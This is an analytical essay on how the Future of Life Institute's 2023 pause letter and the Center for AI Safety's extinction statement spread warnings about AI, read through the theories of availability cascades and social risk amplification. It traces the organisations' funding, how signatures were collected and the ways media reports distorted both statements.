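# Who spread the warning that AI could cause human extinction, and how the media relayed it

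## What are availability entrepreneurs and amplification stations?

An availability entrepreneur is a person or group that keeps a danger in the public eye to spread belief in it. An amplification station is a person, outlet or institution that receives a message about a risk and passes it on in a stronger or weaker form. Both ideas come from research on why societies panic about some dangers and ignore others. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described availability entrepreneurs in 1999. The idea of amplification stations belongs to the social amplification of risk framework, which researchers at Clark University and the institute Decision Research published in 1988.

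Neither group was writing about AI, but their ideas suit the claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans (the extinction claim). Nobody has witnessed such an event, so the public has had to learn about it from other people. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applied the 1988 framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. It found that the public image of AI risk was mostly one of existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, and that this image became popular after the last quarter of 2014. The image came from experts who took public positions rather than from an actual disaster.

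### The heuristic and the cascade

People usually judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give the example of AIDS, whose prevalence people may overestimate if they know several infected people and underestimate if they know none. Publicity has the same effect. People underestimate heart disease, strokes and asthma as causes of death, and grossly overestimate accidents and electrocution, which the media cover far more.

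The shortcut is often sensible, since someone with no data and little time may do best to rely on what comes to mind. But how easily something comes to mind depends heavily on what other people have been talking about, which may not match how often it happens.

There are no past examples of human extinction to recall, but people can picture a scenario, a film scene, or the face of a scientist who gave a warning. Kuran and Sunstein's account covers such cases, because they say the availability heuristic distorts judgement whenever some possibilities are easier to imagine than others. People may overrate the risk of extinction because the images are vivid, or underrate it because they have never experienced anything like it.

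When many people rely on the availability heuristic at once and listen to each other, they can create an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it more often in public. Two motives drive this process.

One is informational, since people want the truth without much effort. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames signals that a certain waste dump is dangerous. Barr would have had major reservations, but believes it because Ames appears to. Cotton would have called the idea silly, but starts to take it seriously on finding that two people believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and accepts the claim without further thought. Entin then reasons that so many friends cannot all be wrong. Nobody in this chain has behaved irrationally, yet the agreement of all five may rest on no more evidence than Ames had, which might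 be none. A small piece of news can therefore overturn the consensus. The process requires that most people lack reliable information of their own. They must also differ in how easily others sway them, because otherwise everyone would shift at the same moment.

The other motive is reputational, because people want others to think well of them. A resident who privately considers the dump harmless may endorse the alarm to avoid seeming stupid or callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this knowledge falsification. It strengthens the informational motive, because the next person cannot see the private doubt and counts the doubter as another believer. Open sceptics also become harder to find, and those who remain begin to doubt their own judgment.

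A striking event usually starts the process. The article's main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste and a neighbourhood had later grown up. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press began to report residents' fears. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife living in the area, noticed the stories. She organised a petition, went from door to door, developed a set speech, became president of the homeowners' association and appeared on national television. She and her neighbours decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she later described as a way of staying in the news. The state agreed to relocate 239 families, President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for waste sites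 over five years. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, later peer-reviewed studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk.

They do not think the outcome was inevitable. The same facts can support very different beliefs, depending on whether a cascade starts and which one. The physics of nuclear power is the same in France and the United States, but France accepts it and the United States fears it.

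### Who the entrepreneurs are

Kuran and Sunstein name Gibbs as a leading availability entrepreneur of the episode. Their abstract defines availability entrepreneurs as activists who manipulate the content of public discourse. The body of the article gives a broader and much less accusatory definition: people who understand how cascades work and try to start one that will advance their agenda. They fix attention on a specific problem, interpret events in a particular way and try to make selected information more salient. Their planned actions to do this are called an availability campaign.

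Availability entrepreneurs can be found throughout society, including in government, the media, charities, companies and households. Their agendas may rest on any mixture of selfish and altruistic motives. Examples include companies that publicise enormous punitive damages awards to win support for changing the law, and environmental groups that invoke the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Entrepreneurs also compete with one another. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, environmental organisations used the disaster to demand stricter safeguards, while the oil and shipping industries drew attention to environmentalists who had raised false alarms. By the same reasoning, somebody who campaigns to persuade the public that AI could not cause human extinction can be an availability entrepreneur too.

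Availability entrepreneurs with skill and money can still fail if their audience is not receptive. Kuran and Sunstein describe an availability market in which only some risks readily set off a cascade. In late twentieth-century America, for example, a campaign against nuclear power had far better prospects than one against sugar.

Availability entrepreneurs can be sincere. Kuran and Sunstein write that many, perhaps most, consider the danger more or less real, because they are as subject to the availability heuristic as anybody else. An anti-nuclear activist whose friends are all anti-nuclear activists, for example, hears about the danger constantly. Availability entrepreneurs can also do good. If people who complain about second-hand smoke seem prissy, or people who warn about global warming get treated as fanatics, many others may share the worry but keep quiet, and no single person can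 change that by speaking up alone. An availability entrepreneur can break the silence, which Kuran and Sunstein consider a vital social service.

Kuran and Sunstein's most instructive example is about suicide hotlines at Christmas. Every December, American media run stories suggesting that suicides rise over the holidays among groups such as people who live alone or cannot afford presents. The suicide rate is not unusually high between Thanksgiving and New Year, and in some years it is slightly below the norm. It usually peaks in summer. Kuran and Sunstein trace the stories to the hotlines, which give reporters information they may not check. The hotlines benefit when December looks bad, because donors give more readily at the end of the tax year.

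It would be easy to stop there and call the hotlines cynical. Kuran and Sunstein decline to. The people who run them want to prevent despair and save lives. The publicity may itself do some damage, since well-publicised suicides tend to prompt others, but the donations may well save more lives than the stories cost. So in one case there is a false impression, a financial interest, a decent purpose and quite possibly a good result. Knowing that somebody ran an availability campaign therefore settles very little about that person's honesty. (Whether it should lower anyone's confidence in the claim is a separate question.)

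In a footnote just before the Love Canal story, the two scholars also admit that they are about to exploit their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic to convince them that the heuristic matters.

### What happens inside a station

Cascade theory explains why people join in, but the older framework is more useful for explaining what happens to the message each time somebody passes it on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes provoke enormous reactions. Their standard case was Three Mile Island. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. The researchers called the reverse pattern attenuation, in which serious hazards such as smoking, indoor radon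 and driving without a seat belt aroused little interest.

Kasperson and colleagues borrowed their model from communications theory. A source sends out a cluster of signals, which together form a message. The message travels through a channel, such as a newspaper, a letter or a conversation, to a transmitter, who decodes it. The transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens or drops others, perhaps adds a few, and sends the new cluster to the next transmitter or to the final receiver. A message about pollution, for instance, may contain a fact (a plant emits so many milligrams a day), an inference (this threatens health), a judgement against some standard (this exceeds the legal limit) and a symbol (the phrase "big business"). They suspected that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful single way to change a message's force.

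Amplification stations are the people and organisations that transmit information about a risk. The original list consists of scientists who communicate risk assessments, institutions that manage risks, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks and public agencies. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) added social media platforms and gave influencers as an example of opinion leaders. Every ordinary recipient is also a station on a small scale.

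The 1988 paper lists seven steps inside a station, some of which concern what the recipient then does about the risk. Four matter most for following a message. Suppose a reporter receives a long technical report about a food additive. She filters it, because only a few of its findings will fit in her article. She decodes those findings, working out what a statistical result means in ordinary words. She attaches value judgements, perhaps that the regulator was slow. Then she passes on the result under a headline. The message can change both when she receives it and when she rewrites it. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, a study of the COVID-19 outbreak, separates individual stations, which follow personal values, from social stations, which follow the rules of a group or institution and of people's roles within it. The same reporter may therefore describe the additive one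 way in print, where she follows her employer's rules, and another way at dinner.

Filtering can start before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when the public was very worried about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency focused on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public therefore heard from the start about exposure through food and water, but not about exposure through the air from leaded petrol.

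Kasperson and colleagues identified four features of information that affect how strongly people respond: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and its symbolic associations. When experts argue in public, people tend to conclude that nobody understands the hazard, and a risk they already feared becomes more frightening. People can also take an event as a sign of something larger. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator or corporate official resigns "in conscience", and the public may infer that the managers are hiding the risks.

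The consequences then spread outward, which the paper compares to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all makers then fell by more than 25 per cent. Ripples can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

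### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk amplified seems to imply that somebody knows its proper size. The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner both raised this problem in 1988, in the same journal that had published the framework, and it has never been fully resolved. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, an essay on the blog of a research centre for food, land use and climate change, points out that one can count how often Twitter users mention the Zika virus, but the framework provides no scale for judging how many mentions are too many, and no midpoint between amplification and attenuation. The essay also complains that "amplified" can mean either that more people talk about a risk or that the talk produces further harm. Saying that someone has amplified a risk also suggests that they are overreacting, while saying that a risk has gone under the radar is a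 call for action on it.

Kasperson and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by denying that there is a "true" risk to contrast with a socially "distorted" one. But their paper also opens with the puzzle of why the public worries about risks that technical experts consider minor, which makes the expert estimate the standard again. According to the 2022 restatement, later researchers, including Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, replied that the field should study how people construct one another's responses instead of asking whose view of the risk is correct. That position is consistent, but without a correct view for comparison, the word "amplified" means very little.

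The objection is stronger for the extinction claim than for Zika or Love Canal, because anyone who says that the media exaggerated the risk of extinction needs to know that risk, and nobody does. At Love Canal, scientists could sample the soil, air and groundwater and later check the residents' health. They have no similar way to check the risk of human extinction. Researchers do state personal probabilities that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, known as p(doom), but these are judgements, not based on any record of past cases.

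One can check for amplification without an opinion about the danger by comparing what a station received with what it passed on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) did this in a laboratory for *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on down the chain. The researchers transcribed every conversation, tracked 61 separate items of information, and had two coders mark each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral about triclosan.

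For each participant they then calculated two ratios, which they call filtering coefficients:

$$k_p^- = \frac{n_p^-}{n_{p-1}^-}, \qquad k_p^+ = \frac{n_p^+}{n_{p-1}^+}$$

Here $n_p^-$ is the number of alarming sentences spoken by the person at position $p$ in the chain, $n_{p-1}^-$ is the number spoken by the person before, and the plus signs mark the same counts for reassuring sentences. A coefficient above 1 means the person added sentences of that kind, and a coefficient below 1 means the person lost some. If someone hears ten alarming and ten reassuring sentences and repeats six of the alarming ones and two of the reassuring ones, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2. The alarming share rises from half to three quarters, even though both counts fall.

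Something like that happened in the experiment. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 items of information, 13 of them reached the second, and three reached the last, all distorted. On average, alarming sentences survived clearly better than reassuring ones. The chains also drifted apart, so that one ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breast-feeding. Listeners moved towards the tone of what they heard, with an estimated pull of 0.45 on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (full adoption). Some participants made the message less alarming. People who ended up more worried about triclosan tended to make it more alarming, though the correlation was weak, at 0.25.

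The method is useful for studying the extinction claim because none of these measurements depends on whether triclosan is dangerous. The results transfer less well. The participants were paid volunteers who talked from memory about a chemical that almost none of them had heard of. A journalist can consult the original document while writing and has an editor, so there is no reason to expect the same coefficients from a newspaper.

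A prank that Kuran and Sunstein recount allows the same comparison outside the laboratory. Journalism students at the University of Tennessee invented a press release from a group opposed to "political correctness" and mailed it to many newspapers. Most ignored it, but many printed the story at once without checking, and one added fabricated details. Because the students had written the release, they knew exactly what each paper had received. A paper that merely repeated it gave the message a larger audience, while the one that added details also changed the content. A station can do either without the other. The whole story was false, so even a perfectly faithful report misled its readers. Comparing input with output can show who changed a message and in which direction, but not whether the original message was true.

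It also needs a single identifiable input. A reporter who has spoken to a dozen people and read several reports has many inputs, and the person who starts a message has none.

### Three tests for an availability entrepreneur

The label "availability entrepreneur" is easy to use against an opponent, so it needs clear criteria. Kuran and Sunstein's account supports three. The person or group must have deliberately tried to make a claim more salient, chosen material or wording for that purpose, and wanted other people to repeat the claim or act on it. These criteria do not depend on whether the claim is true, or on whether the person or group is sincere or has a financial interest.

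Gibbs is clearly an availability entrepreneur. She chose the coffins deliberately, said what they were for, and wanted the government to act. The hotlines also qualify if, as the article suggests, they promoted the Christmas story to bring in donations. Barbara Quimby, a Love Canal resident, probably does not. After tests had found abnormal chromosomes, she sobbed on national television that she "just wanted to be a housewife". Her appearance may have done more than many petitions to draw attention to toxic waste, but nothing in Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests that she planned it or picked her words for effect. For the same reason, a scientist who gives a frank answer to a reporter's question does not qualify, even if the answer is widely reported.

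The tests depend on people's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Outsiders can look at what people said about their plans, when they chose to speak, what they left out and whom they asked to join them. Without such evidence, the fair conclusion is that the question remains open.

A station need not intend to change what people believe or do. The word describes what somebody did to a message, so one person can be both a station and an entrepreneur. Gibbs acted as a station when she turned alarming stories from the *Niagara Falls Gazette* into a speech and carried it from house to house, and she was also an entrepreneur because she did it to get her neighbours to protest. Newspapers are harder to classify. An editor who sharpens a headline to get it noticed is a station, even if the editor doesn't care whether readers believe the claim or act on it. If the paper then runs a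 series meant to force a change in the law, it becomes an entrepreneur as well.

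## How did two organisations use open statements to spread the warning?

Open statements suit these tests because their organisers choose the words, publish them and collect the names of people who agree, so anyone can compare the original with how others interpreted it. Two nonprofits issued open statements about AI in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence about the risk of extinction.

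### Where FLI got its money

FLI dates from 2014. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists five founders: Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tallinn had co-founded Skype, and Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The founders wanted to reduce the danger that powerful technologies, especially AI, pose to humanity's survival.

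Elon Musk was an early funder of FLI. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also given money to FLI. FLI used the donation to start a grant programme for academic researchers, so it did not directly pay for publicity.

A far larger gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a website about advocacy groups, values it at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, though FLI may have received a different amount in cash when it sold the tokens. FLI's *Finances* describes the gift as major and unconditional and Buterin as FLI's largest donor by far, but gives no amount. Part of the money serves as an endowment.

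FLI has lived on that endowment ever since. InfluenceWatch gives its income for 2023 as $624,714, of which one person donated $600,000. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, against spending of about $17 million. In 2025 spending rose to $46.2 million. More than half of that went to other charities as grants, and $5.8 million went on media and outreach, roughly three times the 2024 figure. (FLI has also paid people who make online videos about AI.)

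These accounts make it unlikely that a wish for donations explains FLI's campaigns, since it spent about 200 times as much in 2024 as those donors gave it. The suicide hotlines in Kuran and Sunstein's example, by contrast, had a reason to make December look bad, because publicity brought in donations. But the endowment also has a drawback, because an organisation that can run for years on one gift does not have to keep persuading donors that its warnings are sound.

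FLI also refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. It specifically rules out money from Musk's company SpaceXAI. Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions, but Tallinn, who has donated in the past, helps make them as a member of its five-person board.

### The pause letter

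On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. FLI dated its letter 22 March, and the press began covering it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture.

In 2023 the striking event was a successful product that millions of people could try for themselves, whereas the cascade at Love Canal had begun with an overflowing waste dump. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used that event to define its demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories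 and independent experts were to use the time to write safety rules, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, explains that they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. FLI had sent it out under embargo, meaning recipients agreed not to make it public until a set time, but somebody posted it on social media early.

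The letter is about 600 words long and contains all the parts of a risk message that Kasperson and colleagues described. These are a fact (AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks), an inference (such systems can pose profound risks), a judgement (unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions) and symbols, such as an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds". Two months later the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, summed up the letter in two sentences, and the only words he quoted from it were those about the race and the digital minds. One article is weak evidence, but it fits Kasperson and colleagues' suspicion that symbols matter most to a message's force.

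The letter does not use the word "extinction". FLI came closest in a series of four questions. The first two are about whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. The third is "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The last is about losing control of civilisation. People who worried only about jobs and people who expected AI to kill everyone could both sign the letter in good conscience. FLI gave no probability for any of these outcomes and did not explain how they might happen.

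Critics immediately objected to the letter's demand. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and proposed the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure. It told people who feared that foreign rivals would catch up that six months was too short for that. Others thought the letter advertised the companies' products by making them sound powerful. FLI answered that it assumed AGI was possible and might arrive sooner than many people expected, but admitted that it could be wrong. Some signatories publicly expressed reservations, and FLI conceded that not all of them agreed with it completely.

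After the embargo broke, people also maliciously added the names of others who had never signed. FLI said that it had since improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not give the same assurance about the names further down.

A more serious quarrel arose over a footnote in which FLI cited twelve works to support the letter's opening claim that extensive research had shown profound risks. One was a book by Tegmark, and another was a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. The first on the list was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors about the harms of large language models, such as the prejudices they absorb from their training text. The four protested publicly that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected the harm that companies were already doing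 to people. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist who had co-written another of the twelve, told Reuters that she agreed with parts of the letter but objected to how it cited her work.

FLI correctly reported that these researchers had described serious risks, but it cited a paper about present harms alongside books about superintelligence to support a warning about losing control of civilisation. In the terms of the 1988 framework, FLI was acting as an amplification station for other people's research, and some of those people did not recognise their work in the way FLI used it.

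FLI replied that present and future harms both deserved attention, and it listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among the present ones. That October, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies. Its title included the phrase "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats".

No leading AI company announced the pause. FLI pointed to other results, writing that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. In the same week, another organisation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. FLI described the letter as adding to momentum that went far beyond its own efforts.

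### How 31,810 signatures became "30,000 experts"

Anybody could sign the pause letter through a form on FLI's website, and 31,810 people have signed it. FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories by 31 March 2023. It did not limit either group to people who worked on AI.

Journalists named the most impressive signatories first. Fortune introduced Musk and Wozniak as among the "prominent technologists and artificial intelligence researchers" who had signed, and gave the total separately. Roose's article two months later applied a similar description to all the signatories, calling them "more than 1,000 technologists and researchers". In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the web page for a podcast episode, described the signatories as "more than 30,000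 experts".

The sentence gives the right number of signatories but overstates their expertise. It also says the letter demanded a pause on "AI development", which FLI had expressly ruled out. FLI had asked for a pause only in training the very largest systems. The page presents the letter as part of a debate about whether a superintelligence could destroy humanity, although FLI had also written about propaganda and jobs. All three errors, which appeared within three years of the letter, make it seem more authoritative or more extreme than it was.

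There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. The page introduces an interview with Nate Soares, a researcher who expects AI to wipe out humanity, and covers the three-year-old event in one sentence. Condensing the event that much was enough to cause all three changes. The effect on readers may still be considerable, because somebody who knows little about AI would find 30,000 specialists much more convincing than 30,000 visitors to a website.

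### From computer scientists to unions and religious groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains in *FLI Open Letters* that it uses open letters because individuals need to make their voices heard about new technologies. Its later letters fit that purpose better than the pause letter did. In February 2024, FLI joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter asking governments to act on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The letter has 2,672 signatures.

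The next large campaign came in October 2025, when FLI published a 30-word statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and described them as a bipartisan coalition. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. FLI now gives the total as 134,015, more than four times as many as signed the pause letter.

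The second condition, that the public must consent before anyone builds superintelligence, made the signatures of non-experts matter. A letter that argues from technical knowledge needs signatories who have that knowledge, and a teacher's name adds little. But a teacher who signs a statement with this condition is withholding her own consent, which no expert can do for her. The 134,015 names are still poor evidence of what the public wants, because they belong to people who chose to sign.

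In March 2026 FLI sought support from organisations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of more than 40, including FLI. Among the others are the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of trade unions), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Only a small minority of the endorsers are campaigners against advanced AI, such as Pause AI and ControlAI.

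These groups have little in common beyond a wish to keep people in charge, and FLI's summary of the declaration reflects that. It describes a choice between replacing humans in ever more roles, with power passing to unaccountable institutions, and using AI to protect dignity, liberty and communities. It does not mention extinction. FLI also gained an ally by working on something other than extinction that month, when Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

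CAIS had already built a similar alliance in 2024, when its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most powerful AI systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), supporters included more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and several unions, including SAG-AFTRA. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

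The most likely reason for the change is political. Well-known scientists had got a warning onto front pages in 2023, but no company had paused, and legislators listen to organisations with members who vote. Another possible reason comes from Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability market. Parents, teachers and actors can point to a child harmed by a chatbot or a colleague who has lost work, but there is no such example of extinction. A campaign that starts from familiar harms can therefore draw on more of what people remember, though it risks winning support for a different cause from the one it began with.

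### Twenty-two words about extinction

CAIS started in San Francisco in 2022 under Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. Much of its work is publishing technical research and lending computing power to other AI safety researchers. On 30 May 2023 it released a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". By Roose's count, more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

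The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a preamble explaining its reasons alongside its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, CAIS wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it too.

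Kuran and Sunstein credit some availability entrepreneurs with a very similar service, breaking the silence around a worry many people share. A joint statement lets many people speak at once, so nobody has to go first. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

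The signatures are some evidence of widespread hidden worry, since hundreds of people with reputations to lose put their names to the word "extinction". But CAIS showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, before it reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. An engineer who saw the names of Hinton and her own chief executive on the list had good reasons to sign, whatever she had thought the week before. She may have been glad to say at last what she believed, but she may also have deferred to people who seemed to know more, or found that signing had become the respectable thing to do. We can't distinguish these motives from a list of names, so we can't treat all 350 signatures as independent judgements.

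#### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) came out in May, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over. In it, Hendrycks drew on people's memory of the pandemic, pointing out that pandemics "were not on the public’s radar before COVID-19". On nuclear war, he recalled the conversations scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb. The release also quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb.

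Both comparisons make the reasonable point that a danger can be real before most people have thought about it. They also give readers vivid images for a danger that has none of its own. CAIS chose two dangers that few people doubt are serious. A sceptic could have chosen one that experts feared but that never arrived, and the comparison would have suggested the opposite conclusion.

CAIS was also the first to strengthen its own message. The headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compares the size of the two risks. Reporters who opened the release saw this headline first, but the signatories had agreed only to the sentence, which is about priorities. A government can give two dangers equal priority while believing that one is much less likely than the other.

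#### Why there was no demand

Hendrycks left policy out of the statement on purpose. He told Roose that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because doing so "dilutes the message". The statement was meant to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them. About a week later, though, CAIS reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it supported several policy proposals from researchers who work on present harms, including legal liability for AI developers.

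#### The order of the names

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put Hinton first on its list of signatories, followed by Bengio and then the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It labelled each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were listed as scientists, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as a notable figure. In a 2024 copy of the page, Hendrycks was last among the names that visitors saw before clicking for more. The arrangement made the statement look like a warning from the field's leading scientists and drew attention away from CAIS, which had written it.

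To show journalists why the signatories mattered, the press release stated that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists, and that the signatories included people who had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. It also stated that leaders from Meta had not signed.

The signatories further down the list included a professor of infectious diseases, a former head of the American nuclear regulator and a former UN representative for disarmament. Their backgrounds gave some authority to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not make them experts on AI. The musician Grimes and the actor Ramy Youssef also signed. Roose described the signatories as executives, researchers and engineers "working in A.I.", which left out those from other fields. A much larger mistake of the same kind later led to the claim of 30,000 experts.

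CAIS avoided the problem of false names by confirming each signatory by email or through personal contact before publication. People who signed later had to give a work address and wait to be verified.

### What followed the sentence

In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the online forum post that announced the sentence, CAIS said it hoped to focus "public and international attention" on the risk and bring it further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme. Hendrycks gave a simpler reason in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC, which quoted him in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

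The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) considered its statement a success, saying in *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, that the statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window". It named eleven news organisations that had covered the statement, including the BBC, Reuters, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*, which had put it on the front page. It also counted over 50 other major media engagements during the year. Its two newsletters together had over 7,500 subscribers at the end of 2023, and a year later one of them alone had more than 24,000. None of these figures measures how many people the organisation persuaded.

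Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address, which is the clearest case of a politician passing the message on unchanged. The statement's 22 words take about ten seconds to read aloud, so it was much easier to quote in a speech than the longer pause letter.

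The evidence from Washington is weaker. The Center for AI Safety recalled that Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier, and contrasted this with a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from AGI. But the White House published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement itself, she replied that AI was a very powerful technology whose risks "we must first mitigate", which does not show whether she thought extinction was possible.

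It is hard to credit CAIS's sentence with much of the change in mood, because by the end of May politicians had already seen GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's appearance before the Senate, all within eleven weeks. The sentence may have given them a convenient way to express a concern that was already spreading.

### A long demand or a short sentence

In March, Dori-Hacohen agreed with parts of the pause letter but objected to how it used her work. Her name later appeared under the CAIS sentence. She is only one person, but her case shows how the two designs differed. Readers could object to the letter's diagnosis, demand, deadline or references, while the CAIS sentence contained only one idea to accept.

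For AI companies the difference was greater still. FLI had asked them to stop their most important work, and few people from the leading laboratories signed. CAIS asked them for nothing, and three chief executives did. (Their motives are another matter.)

The sentence drew more signatures by being less specific, so signing it revealed less about what a person believed. One signatory might think there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years and want governments to shut the laboratories down. Another might think the chance is one in a thousand this century and want a few more research grants. Both could sign honestly, and a newspaper could truthfully report that both had warned of extinction. Readers would probably imagine something closer to the first view, because it is more vivid.

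Signatures on the pause letter are ambiguous in a different way. The people who signed it supported a pause, or at least did not mind appearing to, but their reason could have been propaganda, jobs or human extinction. The 2026 podcast page comes close to counting their signatures as support for the extinction claim, which many of them may not have intended. FLI's superintelligence statement is almost as short as the CAIS sentence, but like the pause letter it makes a definite demand, so its signatories have at least said what they want governments to forbid.

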